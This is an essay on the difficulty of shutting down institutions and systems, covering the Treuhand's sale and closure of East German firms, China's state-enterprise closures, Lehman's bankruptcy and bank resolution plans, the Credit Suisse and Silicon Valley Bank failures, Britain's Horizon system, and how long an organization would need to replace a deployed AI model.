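Finishing the plant leaves the state 20 better off than abandoning it, so the state makes the second payment. Managers can predict this. They may know that a project is bad when the state doesn't, but they have little reason to hold it back if they expect the second payment. For this reason, Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, treat the soft budget constraint as a commitment problem.

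Closing a plant also costs money, as closing a government agency does. Suppose severance, unemployment benefits and unrest would cost the state 30, and the finished plant would return only 80:

finish: 80 − 100 = −20

close: −30

The state still finishes the plant because it loses less that way. If closure costs 30, it will pay to finish any plant that returns more than 70.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to spread credit among several lenders. If the first lender has no money left, the firm has to persuade a second one. The first lender would then have to share any gains, so it has less reason to supervise the plant closely. If looser supervision cuts the return from 120 to 95, nobody will lend the second 100. Managers who expect this will propose fewer bad projects, though some slow projects that deserve the money may also go without it. A socialist state, by contrast, was close to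 being a single lender that could always find more money.

### How the Treuhand sorted East Germany's firms

In 1990 a new public agency, the Treuhandanstalt, or Treuhand, took over East Germany's state firms. There were about 8,500 of them, with more than four million workers, nearly half of everyone employed in East Germany (Allen, *Investing Foreigners in Eastern Germany*, 2023). The law required the agency to sell firms as fast as it could and liquidate those that couldn't compete.

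Few East German state enterprises could cover their costs. The switch to West Germany's currency and new union agreements had pushed up labor costs, while the firms' export markets in the Soviet Union were collapsing. *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk, 2023) cites an earlier study of 183 major East German enterprises, in which all but one had production costs above their revenues.

The Treuhand split up the large conglomerates and asked each firm for a balance sheet and a business plan. A committee of auditors, bankers and financial managers then graded the larger firms from one, for profitable firms that needed no restructuring, to six, for firms that had no future even with restructuring and that the agency should liquidate. The agency's board usually followed the committee's advice. Fifteen regional offices handled most firms with fewer than 1,500 workers and did not use standard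 grades.

The grades only loosely predicted which firms would find a buyer. About 80% of the firms with the best grade did, as did about half of those with the worst. One reason for the weak link may be that the Treuhand offered buyers cash and debt relief and covered the cost of cleaning up pollution. This help was often worth more than the price of the firm.

In December 1994 the Treuhand had only 65 firms left to sell, according to Czada (1995). Of the roughly 12,500 firms that existed after the conglomerates were split, it had sold 53%, closed 30%, returned 13% to former owners and given 2.5% to local governments, according to the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Treuhandanstalt und Wirtschaftsumbau* (2020). That makes about 3,750 closures in four and a half years.

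A sale often saved only part of a firm. Kühl (1994), in *Treuhand*, surveyed firms that April to trace the 3.5 million jobs that had existed in July 1990. Fully privatized firms employed just under a million people, parts of firms that had become independent employed another 400,000, and firms the Treuhand still held employed 5% of the original total. Together they had about 1.6 million jobs, less than half the 1990 figure. Other estimates of the loss are higher, such as the 2.5 million jobs in Eisenhammer's *Germans pay a price for freedom fire sale*.

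The Treuhand had asked buyers to commit to jobs and investment as well as a price. They promised 1.5 million jobs, but the early contracts had no penalties for falling short. In 1992 the Treuhand's president, Birgit Breuel, estimated that buyers were not keeping 20% to 30% of these promises, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Auflösung der Treuhandanstalt (30. Dezember 1994)*.

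The Treuhand raised about DM 67 billion from sales but still ended with a deficit of DM 256 billion, which the federal government absorbed. That was DM 64,000 for each of the four million original jobs. The money went mainly on restructuring firms, paying off their old debts and cleaning up pollution, and very little of it was compensation. Mergele and colleagues note that the agency's opening balance sheet already showed a shortfall of DM 250 billion. Selling the firms more skilfully might have reduced the deficit, but the agency probably inherited most of it with the firms.

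### Closing firms became harder

Workers protested against many closures and sales, and some went on hunger strike. In 1991 an assassin killed Detlev Rohwedder, Breuel's predecessor. The Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, is usually suspected of the killing.

Political opposition probably did more to change the policy. In October 1991 Franz Steinkühler, head of the metalworkers' union, proposed a state holding company that would keep important firms and restructure them over many years. Opposition politicians took up the idea. Then East German members of Chancellor Helmut Kohl's own party rebelled and demanded that the Treuhand sell more slowly and repair firms itself. In January 1992 Kohl asked the agency to preserve as many industries as possible, at least "in their core".

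A German-language history from the Bundesstiftung Aufarbeitung, a foundation that supports research on the East German dictatorship, concludes that the Treuhand could no longer keep up its 1991 policy of quickly closing firms it couldn't sell. The steelworks in Eisenhüttenstadt shows why. East Germany had founded the town in the 1950s to house a steel industry, and nearly everyone there depended on the plant. At the end of 1992 the plant had no buyer, but politicians ruled out closing it. The Treuhand cut the workforce to about a third and sold the plant to a foreign investor in 1994.

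Steel customers would hardly have noticed the closure, because the world already had more steelmaking capacity than it needed. The plant was entrenched because its workers and their town had no other employer to replace it, whereas Andersen's clients had worried about finding another auditor.

As unemployment rose, closing the next firm became politically harder. In the example above, if the closure cost rises from 30 to 50, the state will finish a plant that returns only 60. Mergele and colleagues cite earlier research on the Treuhand's contracts that fits this pattern. It found that large firms received disproportionate subsidies and that this bias grew over time. The researcher's explanation was that liquidation had become politically impossible where unemployment was high.

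The agency responded by selling faster. In spring 1992 it introduced bonuses that let managers add substantially to their salaries by closing more deals. Quarterly sales rose from 1,309 at the start of 1992 to 2,228 that summer, though many of those deals had long been under negotiation. Managers usually gain from keeping an organization alive, but these managers earned more by selling off what theirs owned. The bonuses also gave them a reason to offer buyers generous terms at the taxpayer's expense. Federal auditors criticized both the bonuses and the concessions to buyers.

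The agency also had a deadline, since parliament had funded it only through 1994. In 1992 the finance ministry confirmed that it expected the Treuhand to close by then. Breuel unscrewed the sign at the entrance herself on December 30, 1994. A successor agency then checked whether buyers kept their promises.

### Did the Treuhand close the right firms?

Many East Germans believed that the Treuhand had shut down healthy firms, perhaps to protect West German companies from competition. Mergele and colleagues tested this with data on 6,190 firms. They measured productivity by revenue per worker, mostly in 1991, and compared it with what happened to each firm. The agency sold fewer than 40% of the least productive firms and about 70% of the most productive. It also sold the most productive ones about five months sooner.

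The differences remained among firms in the same industry and state. Firms that started out more productive were also more likely to be operating twenty years later. Firms with West German owners survived more often than firms with East German owners, which is evidence against the idea that West Germans bought competitors to close them.

However, the researchers predicted that ten-year survival would have been about the same if the Treuhand had just sold the most productive firms. The Berlin headquarters did better than this simple rule, but the regional offices did worse, possibly because they had less information and fewer staff.

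These results make it unlikely that the Treuhand closed firms at random or sabotaged the best ones, but they can't show that each closure was right. About 30% of the most productive firms also closed, and nobody can observe how a closed firm would have done with new machines and a few years of support. Revenue per worker in 1991 is also a harsh measure for a firm that had just lost its export markets.

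The Treuhand's effect on ownership has outlasted the agency. West Germans bought many of the most productive firms. Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, complained in a 1994 motion that East Germans had received only 6% of the firms by value, and that offering more than ten thousand firms at once had made prices collapse. Most East Germans had too little money to compete for large firms. Several other post-communist countries gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Doing so in East Germany would have spread ownership more widely but would not have brought in new capital or managers. Thirty years later, only about one in ten East Germans thought the Treuhand had done its job well.

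### China keeps the large firms and releases the small

China's state firms as a group lost money for the government in 1995. Two years later the Communist Party adopted a policy under the slogan "Grasp the large, let go of the small". The state would merge its large firms into groups that it still controlled, and sell or close the small ones.

*Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (Hsieh and Song, 2015) provides the best evidence on what followed, using a government survey to track Chinese industrial firms. Between 1991 and 1995, 0.9% of state firms closed each year, compared with 13.2% of private ones. Between 1998 and 2007, the rate for state firms was also 13.2%. Over nine years, about 8% of state firms would close at the old rate and about 72% at the new one.

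| State-owned industrial firms of 1998, by 2007 | Firms | Workers in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 38,100 | 15.1 million |
| Privatized | 5,000 | 3.2 million |
| Still state-owned | 7,600 | 12.7 million |

Three-quarters of the firms closed, but they had employed only about half the workers. The firms that stayed in state hands also cut jobs, from 12.7 million to 9.3 million. Counts that include other kinds of state firms are much higher. *Privatization and Productivity in China* (Chen, Igami and colleagues, 2018) reports that the number of state firms fell from about 238,000 in 1998 to 116,000 in 2007.

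Some state enterprises closed as legal entities, but their businesses continued under new companies. The Shanghai steelmaker Baoshan technically closed in 2000, but a new company took over its assets and sold shares to the public while the state kept control. Hsieh and Song tried to identify such cases by matching names, addresses and phone numbers, but they may have missed some.

The government decided which firms to give up, though managers could sometimes bargain over how. Chen and colleagues describe interviews at seven successfully privatized firms. Officials had first wanted to close most of them, but managers bought six of them instead. But among 24 well-known public-sector firms in one business history, one was privatized through a management buyout, and eight others came into conflict with the government. Those conflicts typically ended with the managers' arrest and the firm's liquidation.

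### What laid-off workers received

China's state firms laid off 28.18 million people between 1998 and 2003, according to the government white paper *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (Xinhua, 2004). State firms had traditionally looked after their own workers, and unemployment insurance was too weak to support so many people, so in 1998 the government set up three layers of support. Firms with laid-off workers had to open re-employment centers, which paid a living allowance and insurance contributions for up to three years and offered training and job advice. Anyone still out of work could then draw unemployment insurance for up to two years. The third layer was a minimum allowance for poor urban households.

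A second white paper, Xinhua's *China's social security white paper (full text)* (2004), reports that about 24 million people registered at the centers, that nearly 19 million of them found new jobs, and that everyone who registered got their allowance in full and on time.

*The Precarity of Layoffs and State Compensation* gives a very different account, in which many workers received nothing, others received far too little, and fewer than 20% had found new work even after a few years. The accounts may differ partly because they count different people, or because any odd job was counted as re-employment. But the complaint about missing payments is believable because local governments, insurance funds and the firms themselves were each supposed to pay a third of the centers' costs. A bankrupt firm couldn't pay its share, so the money was most likely to run out where workers needed it most.

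The central government set aside 73.1 billion yuan for the program over the six years. That was about 2,600 yuan for each person laid off, less than a third of the average city resident's disposable income in 2003 (8,472 yuan). Laid-off workers protested in many cities. The number of people on the minimum allowance rose from 1.84 million in 1998 to 21.9 million in June 2005, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers*. The average payment was 154 yuan a month, about 12% of an urban worker's average income.

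### Did the closures make China more productive?

The firms that China closed produced roughly a third as much per worker as the private firms that survived, but Hsieh and Song estimate that closures and privatizations together accounted for only about 3% of industrial growth between 1998 and 2007. They estimate that closures alone raised output in 2007 by 0.3%, because the gain from moving workers to better firms barely exceeded the loss of the closed firms' output. On a different assumption about surplus workers, closures slightly lowered output.

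Changes at surviving state firms, together with the creation of new ones, accounted for 21% of growth. Output per worker at the surviving firms rose from about 60% of the private level to about 75%. Hsieh and Song suggest better management and more competition as reasons. Another possible reason, based on Kornai's theory, is that managers who had once counted on rescue saw thousands of other firms close and concluded that theirs could be next. Hsieh and Song's estimate for closures leaves out any such effect, so it may be too low.

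It is less clear whether selling a firm worked better than keeping it. Chen and colleagues found that privatization raised productivity by 43% in the short run and a further 50% in the long run. Hsieh and Song found that the average state firm improved about as much as the average privatized one, but that results differed greatly by size. The largest tenth of state firms rose from 30–40% of the productivity of similar private firms to about 60%, while the smallest firms the state kept fell from 80–90% to about 40%. For small firms, at least, selling seems to have been the better choice.

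The budget constraint also stayed soft in one respect. In 2007 state firms still produced less than half as much per unit of capital as private firms, and this had improved little by 2012, as would be expected if they could still borrow too easily. After the steelmaker ShaoSteel lost almost $400 million in about four years, a larger state group bought it in 2012 instead of letting it close. The buyer replaced the senior managers, so this was more than a simple bailout. Hsieh and Song's data end in 2012, so they don't show how many failing firms credit was still keeping alive in 2025 and 2026.

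### What made closure on this scale possible?

In East Germany, the regime that had rescued the firms and the ministries that had planned their production were gone, and the new federal government had no obligations to the managers. West Germany also covered the costs, and its laws and welfare system applied in the East immediately. By February 1991, 22% of East German employees were on short-time work, a scheme for workers whose firms have too little for them to do. An independent East Germany would have struggled to afford any of this.

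West Germany's wealth also made some closures harder, because everyone knew that the government could afford another rescue. In Dewatripont and Maskin's terms, it was a single lender with plenty of money. The 1994 deadline limited how long the Treuhand could support firms, but it didn't stop the agency from subsidizing their sale.

China closed state firms on a mass scale without a change of regime or help from a rich neighbor. The Party controlled the firms, the courts and the careers of local officials. The protests led to more welfare payments but did not stop the closures. State firms closed even faster between 2007 and 2012, at 15.8% a year. In Germany, by contrast, unions and members of parliament forced the government to change its policy within about two years.

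Growth also helped China's economy as a whole absorb the job losses. By 2007, private industrial firms founded since 1998 employed 30.8 million people, twice as many as had worked at the state firms that closed. A new electronics factory on the coast was still little use to a fifty-year-old machinist in the northeast. East Germany had no comparable boom, and many of the new jobs were in the West.

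The state already owned the firms, so neither government had to buy out shareholders as Parliament did with the East India Company. Most of the loss fell on workers, who had no legal claim to their factories. They had the most influence where a single employer supported a whole town. China avoided much of this pressure by keeping its largest firms. German politicians made an exception for Eisenhüttenstadt, although the law provided none for large firms.

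## Planning a shutdown in advance: banks after 2008

Governments propped up failing factories to protect workers and their towns, but they rescue large banks mainly because one bank's failure can spread to its customers and to other banks. In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed without a rescue, and the damage helped persuade governments to make large banks plan their own closure while they are still healthy.

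### Lehman's bankruptcy

Lehman Brothers traded securities for itself and its clients and helped companies sell shares to investors. It had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries. Fleming and Sarkar report in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that its managers avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they thought planning for it would bring it about. The worry was reasonable, since clients may leave a firm if they learn it is consulting bankruptcy lawyers. Lehman hired its bankruptcy lawyers on September 10, 2008, was still considering a six-month wind-down on September 14, and filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

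Lehman's parent company held most of the group's cash, so its bankruptcy left the London brokerage with about 5,500 staff and no money to pay them. According to *LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), the accountants who took charge borrowed $100 million for salaries and other essential costs, and within weeks they sold the share-trading business to the Japanese bank Nomura, which saved 2,400 jobs. They also found that the brokerage depended on more than 2,000 computer applications, and had to work out quickly which 120 were critical.

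Clients couldn't access their assets in the meantime. About 700 hedge funds and investment firms lost control of $23 billion in assets, according to *Lehman May Return Frozen Hedge Fund Assets By 2010* (Burroughes, 2009). These funds couldn't sell shares they owned while markets were crashing.

Customers of Lehman's New York brokerage fared better. The Federal Reserve lent the brokerage $20 billion to $28 billion a day for three days, which kept it running until the British bank Barclays could take it over. These customers eventually recovered all of the almost $190 billion they were owed, according to *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. About half of the claims moved quickly to Barclays and other solvent brokers. The rest, mostly from institutions, took until March 2013 to resolve.

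### How 900,000 contracts ended

Lehman was also a party to more than 900,000 *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When an American company goes bankrupt, the law normally stops creditors from collecting their debts one by one, but the other party to a derivative can cancel it at once. The group's parent company had guaranteed almost all of Lehman's derivatives, so its bankruptcy counted as a default on them even if the subsidiary that signed the contract had not yet filed for bankruptcy. Of the contracts, 733,000 had ended by November 13.

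Suppose a town has borrowed at a floating interest rate and has a contract with Lehman that in effect fixes the rate. If rates have risen since the town signed, the contract is worth money to the town, which can cancel it and claim that value from Lehman. If rates have fallen, the town has to pay Lehman to cancel. Many counterparties that would have had to pay refused to cancel and stopped making their regular payments.

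Even the canceled contracts were hard to settle, because a counterparty's claim depended mainly on the cost of replacing the contract. Dealers' buying and selling prices were far apart in late 2008, so a contract with a fair value of zero might cost $1 million to replace, which the counterparty could claim from Lehman. Lehman had settled only 6% of its derivatives agreements by July 2009 and 46% by September 2010.

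### What did the disorder cost?

Creditors of the London brokerage got their first payment in November 2012, and their original claims were paid in full by April 2014. They also received interest, but the court process lasted until October 8, 2025. Outside creditors in the main American case recovered only about 31% of what Lehman owed them. Discounted to 2008 to allow for the delay, those payments were worth an estimated 21% to 26% of the claims, according to Liberty Street Economics. The American case was still open in 2026 because of one disputed claim, according to ElevenFlo's *Lehman reports $129.5 billion distributed after 32nd plan payment*.

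Liberty Street Economics estimates that the American bankruptcy destroyed $46 billion to $63 billion, or 15% to 21% of Lehman's assets. The upper figure has four parts:

| Source of loss | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fees and expenses | 6 |
| Creditors' assets tied up during the case | 15 |
| Indirect costs, such as business lost before the filing | up to 19 |
| Clients' lost relationships with Lehman as a seller of their shares | 23 |

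Planning could not have prevented all of this. Companies that relied on Lehman to sell their shares would have lost their bank even in an orderly liquidation. A plan could most plausibly have reduced the harm caused by delay.

Fleming and Sarkar also cite an estimate that the abrupt filing cost Lehman as much as $75 billion, including $48 billion that it could otherwise have collected on derivatives. Others think Lehman lost little on derivatives, because courts later threw out some of the counterparties' inflated claims.

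### How a resolution plan works

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Because every large bank has to write one, having a plan no longer suggests that a bank is in trouble.

A plan starts with the bank's *critical functions*, the services whose sudden loss would harm the wider economy, such as processing payments. The bank then has to work out which of its companies provide each one. This is hard because a bank's businesses often don't match its legal structure. One subsidiary might process payments with staff employed by another and software licensed to a third. If the company that holds the license goes bankrupt, the payments could stop even though the company processing them is healthy.

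The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and handles failed banks. Its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how it would close one of the largest American banking groups. Bankruptcy is still the normal route, but the act gives the FDIC a backup for cases where bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC must both recommend using it, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the president. If the bank's board objects, a court has 24 hours to review the decision.

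The FDIC would then take over only the parent company and move its subsidiaries to a new *bridge company*, a temporary owner that keeps them running. A short legal pause stops counterparties from canceling their derivatives just because the parent has failed, giving the FDIC time to transfer the contracts. The FDIC would replace the most senior managers but keep most of the staff. The old parent's shareholders and most of its lenders would be left with claims on whatever the bridge company turns out to be worth. The FDIC would sell some businesses, wind down others and return the rest to private owners. It expects this to take nine months or longer.

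### Turning debt into shares

This works only if the parent company has borrowed enough from investors who can bear losses. Regulators therefore make the largest banks issue long-term debt for this purpose. Converting such debt into shares to cover a loss is called a *bail-in*. Here is a simple bank that loses 10:

| | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
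| Deposits and other debts of the subsidiaries | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Parent's long-term debt | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity | 8 | −2 | 10 |

After the loss, the group owes 92 but has only 90. The old shareholders lose their 8. The parent's lenders give up their claim to 12 and get shares worth 10, so they recover about 83%. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank again has more assets than debts.

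The parent's debt and equity can cover a loss of up to 20. If the bank lost 25, its remaining assets of 75 would not cover the subsidiaries' debts of 80, and some subsidiaries might have to go through separate insolvency proceedings.

A bail-in also doesn't bring in any cash. If depositors withdraw 30 over a few days and most of the bank's money is in loans that won't be repaid for years, the bank has to borrow, however healthy it looks in the last column. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC borrow from a Treasury-backed fund for this. If the failed group's assets don't cover the loan, other financial companies have to repay the rest.

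### Why didn't Switzerland use its plan for Credit Suisse?

In March 2023 clients withdrew so much money from Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, that it faced immediate insolvency, according to the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023). The bank had a resolution plan. FINMA had rated its crisis planning green, the best of three ratings (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says*, 2023). But on March 19 the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

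The Swiss authorities feared that winding Credit Suisse down would cause a much wider financial crisis. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that "a globally active systemically important bank cannot simply be wound up", as reported in BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). She said that doing so was legally possible but would cause considerable economic damage. A bail-in would also have affected American bondholders, and staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission expected legal challenges under securities law.

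Arturo Bris, a finance professor in Switzerland, called the rules for closing large banks "totally useless" in practice because they didn't allow for how quickly authorities must act in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators and central bankers, judged that the takeover had preserved financial stability. BusinessLIVE reports that the board also asked why the authorities had not used the plan. A Swiss expert group, in a report published by the Swiss Federal Department of Finance, left open whether the plan could have worked or whether officials thought it too risky.

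Socialist states faced a similar choice with loss-making factories, which could cost less to rescue than to close. A resolution plan is meant to make closure cheaper than a rescue. But on the weekend when ministers decide, they have to believe that closure is cheaper, and the Swiss ministers evidently didn't. Their choice may also have led other large banks to expect a rescue.

The merger also made the next crisis harder to handle. The expert group pointed out that no Swiss bank will be able to take over UBS if it gets into trouble. Prosecutors had a similar problem with the four large accounting firms left after Andersen's collapse.

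### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed nine days before the Credit Suisse takeover. The FDIC normally insures deposits only up to $250,000, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The government protected every depositor in full, using an exception that lets the FDIC choose a more expensive solution when financial stability is at risk. Officials said they wanted to strengthen public confidence in the banking system. One objection is that large depositors now have less reason to care whether their bank is safe.

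The FDIC kept Silicon Valley Bank running as a bridge bank. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, argues that this was costly. Hill compares a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" because Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed two days later, kept losing deposits and value after the FDIC took over. The government had guaranteed the deposits, so fear of losing money can't fully explain the withdrawals. Some customers may have preferred a bank whose future was settled.

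The bridge banks also needed a lot of cash. After First Republic Bank also failed in May, the FDIC owed the Federal Reserve $273 billion. The Federal Reserve's penalty rate alone cost the deposit insurance fund about $1 billion.

Hill would rather sell a failed bank over a weekend and use a bridge bank only if no buyer is ready. He wants banks to be able to give potential buyers complete records quickly. A weekend sale keeps the failed bank from losing value in a bridge bank, but for the largest banks the only plausible buyers may be other very large banks.

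Under the plan for the largest banking groups, the parent fails while its banks stay open under their usual names. The FDIC had never used this plan as of April 2024, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure did not test it directly. Depositors at these banks might be calmer than those at a bridge bank, but they might still move their money after reading that the parent had failed.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

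American regulators have become more satisfied with the largest banks' plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in May that it and the FDIC had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Four of the American banks had also fixed weaknesses in their plans for derivatives. This is only modestly reassuring, since Credit Suisse's planning had a good rating too. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, an FDIC board member, abstained from the vote to release the feedback because he saw problems with the planning process.

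The FDIC has been loosening its rules for individual banks, which are separate from those for whole banking groups. In April 2025 it stopped requiring these banks to build their plans around a bridge bank. In June 2026 it proposed raising the threshold for filing a plan from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 covered banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). It also excused all covered banks from filing in October 2026 and in 2027, according to KPMG. The proposal did not include the Dodd-Frank requirements for large groups, Freshfields notes.

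Hill, by then the FDIC's chairman, complained that the old plans were long narratives that left out what the agency needed most. In his 2025 speech he gave the example of a list of key employees, which goes out of date after it is put in a plan. It is more useful for a bank to be able to produce an accurate list on the day it fails.

In Switzerland, FINMA (2025) concluded that UBS could survive a failure through a bail-in, but that its emergency plan was not yet ready to use. UBS still had to integrate that plan with its resolution plan. FINMA has since approved UBS's separate plan for recovering from a crisis before the bank fails, according to FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*.

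### Resolution plans for AI developers

A brief search found no published proposal to make AI developers or their large customers write plans like these, though one may exist. The nearest proposals are about dangerous AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses China's AI safety standards, suggests that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what safety measures they will take if they find any. The American policy group ARI (2026) proposes federal safety standards for a handful of leading developers, with independent checks and confidential reporting on how far they have automated AI research.

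A bank's resolution plan is instead meant to keep customers' services running when the bank fails. A hospital that relied on an AI model would need a similar plan in case the developer closed. Hill's objection to lists would apply even more strongly to that plan, because Anthropic gives as little as 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a list of the models a hospital used in January could be out of date by April. A yearly test in which the hospital switched to a substitute would be more useful, though it would cost more and might disrupt patients' care.

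## What makes an AI system hard to remove

A hospital that practiced switching to a substitute model would probably find the model the easiest part to replace. An organization that has used an AI system for a year or two has usually built other things around it, and each of these also takes time to replace.

### Layers of dependence

A government office that uses an AI model to read disability claims and draft decisions depends first on access to the model. If it buys models through a cloud platform that offers several, it can switch to another developer's model in a day. If it has to run a new competition among suppliers, getting a contract could take a year.

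The office also depends on its prompts, which are written instructions to the model, and its tools, which are programs the model can use, such as a search of the office's records. Staff will have adjusted both to suit one model. A different model may respond differently to the same prompts, so someone has to rewrite them and run old claims through the new model to compare the results. This might take a few days for one task and a few months for hundreds.

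Some of the office's software may come from other firms that built their products on the same model. The office can't rewrite those products, so it has to buy replacements or wait for the suppliers to change models, and either could take months. For example, a developer with 180 days to leave OpenAI's Agent Builder might have kept its own customers waiting for most of that time.

An office that handles medical records usually also needs security reviewers to certify a system before staff can use it. They certified the old model in a particular setup, so a new model may need a new review. That review can take months, and hiring more programmers won't speed it up.

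Staff habits take less time to change. People learn where a model tends to make mistakes and how closely to check its work. With a new model they may check the wrong things at first, and they need a few weeks of training and practice. Some may also miss the old model, as users of GPT-4o did.

The hardest layer to replace may be the skills that people lost while the model did the work. Without AI, the office needs people who can decide claims themselves. Staff who used to do this could probably relearn it in weeks or months. If they have left and the newer staff never learned, the office has to train people from scratch, which could take years.

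### How long does removal take?

Suppose the office needs 1 day to switch models, 30 days to reconfigure its prompts and software, 180 days to get the new system certified and 60 days to retrain its staff. If it does these one after another, removal takes:

1 + 30 + 180 + 60 = 271 days

The reviewers can't certify the new system until someone has configured it, and staff can't practice on it before then either. But the retraining doesn't have to wait for the certification. If the office does both at the same time, the longer of the two sets the pace:

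1 + 30 + max(180, 60) = 211 days

Project managers call the longest chain of steps that depend on one another the *critical path*. Here it runs through switching, reconfiguring and certifying. Faster retraining doesn't help at all, because the office would still be waiting for the reviewers:

| Plan | Days |
|---|---|
| All four steps in sequence | 271 |
| Certification and retraining at the same time | 211 |
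| The same, with retraining cut to 30 days | 211 |
| The same, with certification cut to 90 days | 121 |
| A substitute already configured and certified | 61 |

In the last plan, the office has prepared a second model in advance, so it needs only a day to switch and 60 days to retrain staff. If staff had also practiced on the second model, the whole change could take a day. But the office has to maintain two systems while using only one.

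The office can use these figures to work out how long it needs the old system to keep running. A 211-day wind-down is merely annoying if the office is switching to a cheaper model. But if it has to stop using the old model today because the model is dangerous, people will have to do the work by hand for 211 days, or the work won't get done.

### Why Britain's Post Office still uses Horizon

Horizon is the computer system that British post offices use for sales and accounts. Although it isn't AI, it shows how long an organization can keep using software it wants to remove. The technology company Fujitsu has run it under a contract signed in July 1999. Branch managers complained that Horizon showed shortfalls in their accounts that weren't real. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, and courts convicted hundreds of managers of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

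In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, as Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports. But the judge found the version in use in 2019 "relatively robust", according to a Post Office board paper (2019). This may have made it easier to justify keeping the system while looking for a replacement.

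Seven years later, the Post Office still uses Horizon. By early 2024 it had tried several times to get out of the Fujitsu contract and had extended the contract after each failed attempt, according to The Stack. A plan to move Horizon to a new cloud provider had run into difficulties, according to a 2023 Post Office notice. The Post Office was also building a replacement, which was due in March 2024 at a cost of £200 million. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that the cost rose to as much as £2 billion. In 2025 the Post Office gave up on that project and looked for outside suppliers instead, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

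The Post Office extended its Horizon contract with Fujitsu to March 2027 for £41 million. Its official notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), explains why it couldn't change supplier sooner. Horizon is written in outdated versions of programming languages and combines five systems, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, so another company couldn't simply take it over. Similar systems were on sale, but none met all of the Post Office's needs without a lot of extra work.

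The notice also shows how a series of reasonable extensions can add up. Procurement rules allowed this extension partly because it cost less than half of the contract's original value of about £847 million (it cost 4.8%). But the contract's total value had by then reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original, though part of the increase may be inflation. Each year, paying for one more year was cheaper than having no system. The state in Dewatripont and Maskin's example keeps paying for a bad factory for much the same reason.

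The Post Office began looking for new suppliers in the summer of 2025. In June 2026 it delayed signing one of the contracts for the third time, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026), but by August it had signed them all, according to Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Accenture will first take over running the old system from Fujitsu, which requires transferring "key people" as well as knowledge, according to Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. The suppliers will then introduce the new system in phases across more than 11,500 branches. Fujitsu will stay until the parties agree on an exit date, and the contract might need another 6 to 12 months after March 2027, according to the 2025 notice.

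By the 2020s few people defended Horizon, but the lack of a substitute was enough to keep it running. The steelworks at Eisenhüttenstadt had plenty of substitutes, but a whole town defended it.

An AI model is much easier to replace than Horizon, because several companies sell models that do similar work. The software that organizations build around a model is more like Horizon, especially if it grows for years and only a few people understand it. AI can now write much of the code for a replacement, so replacing a system like Horizon might take less time today. AI would help less with contracts, testing and training the staff of thousands of branches.

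### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

How hard an AI system is to remove depends partly on whether people could still do the work without any AI after relying on it for months. Outages and switching bills don't answer this question, because an outage can show only how much work stops over a few hours, and a bill can show only what it costs to replace one model with another. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen.

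*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the tool was active on some days and off on others. The paper compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

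| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the tool, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors may not have lost any skill, and better concentration might have restored their old rate. Three months would also be a very short time to forget something they had done for an average of about 28 years.

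The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues argue that reliance on AI had made the doctors worse, so the tool made up only part of the loss. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take many more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

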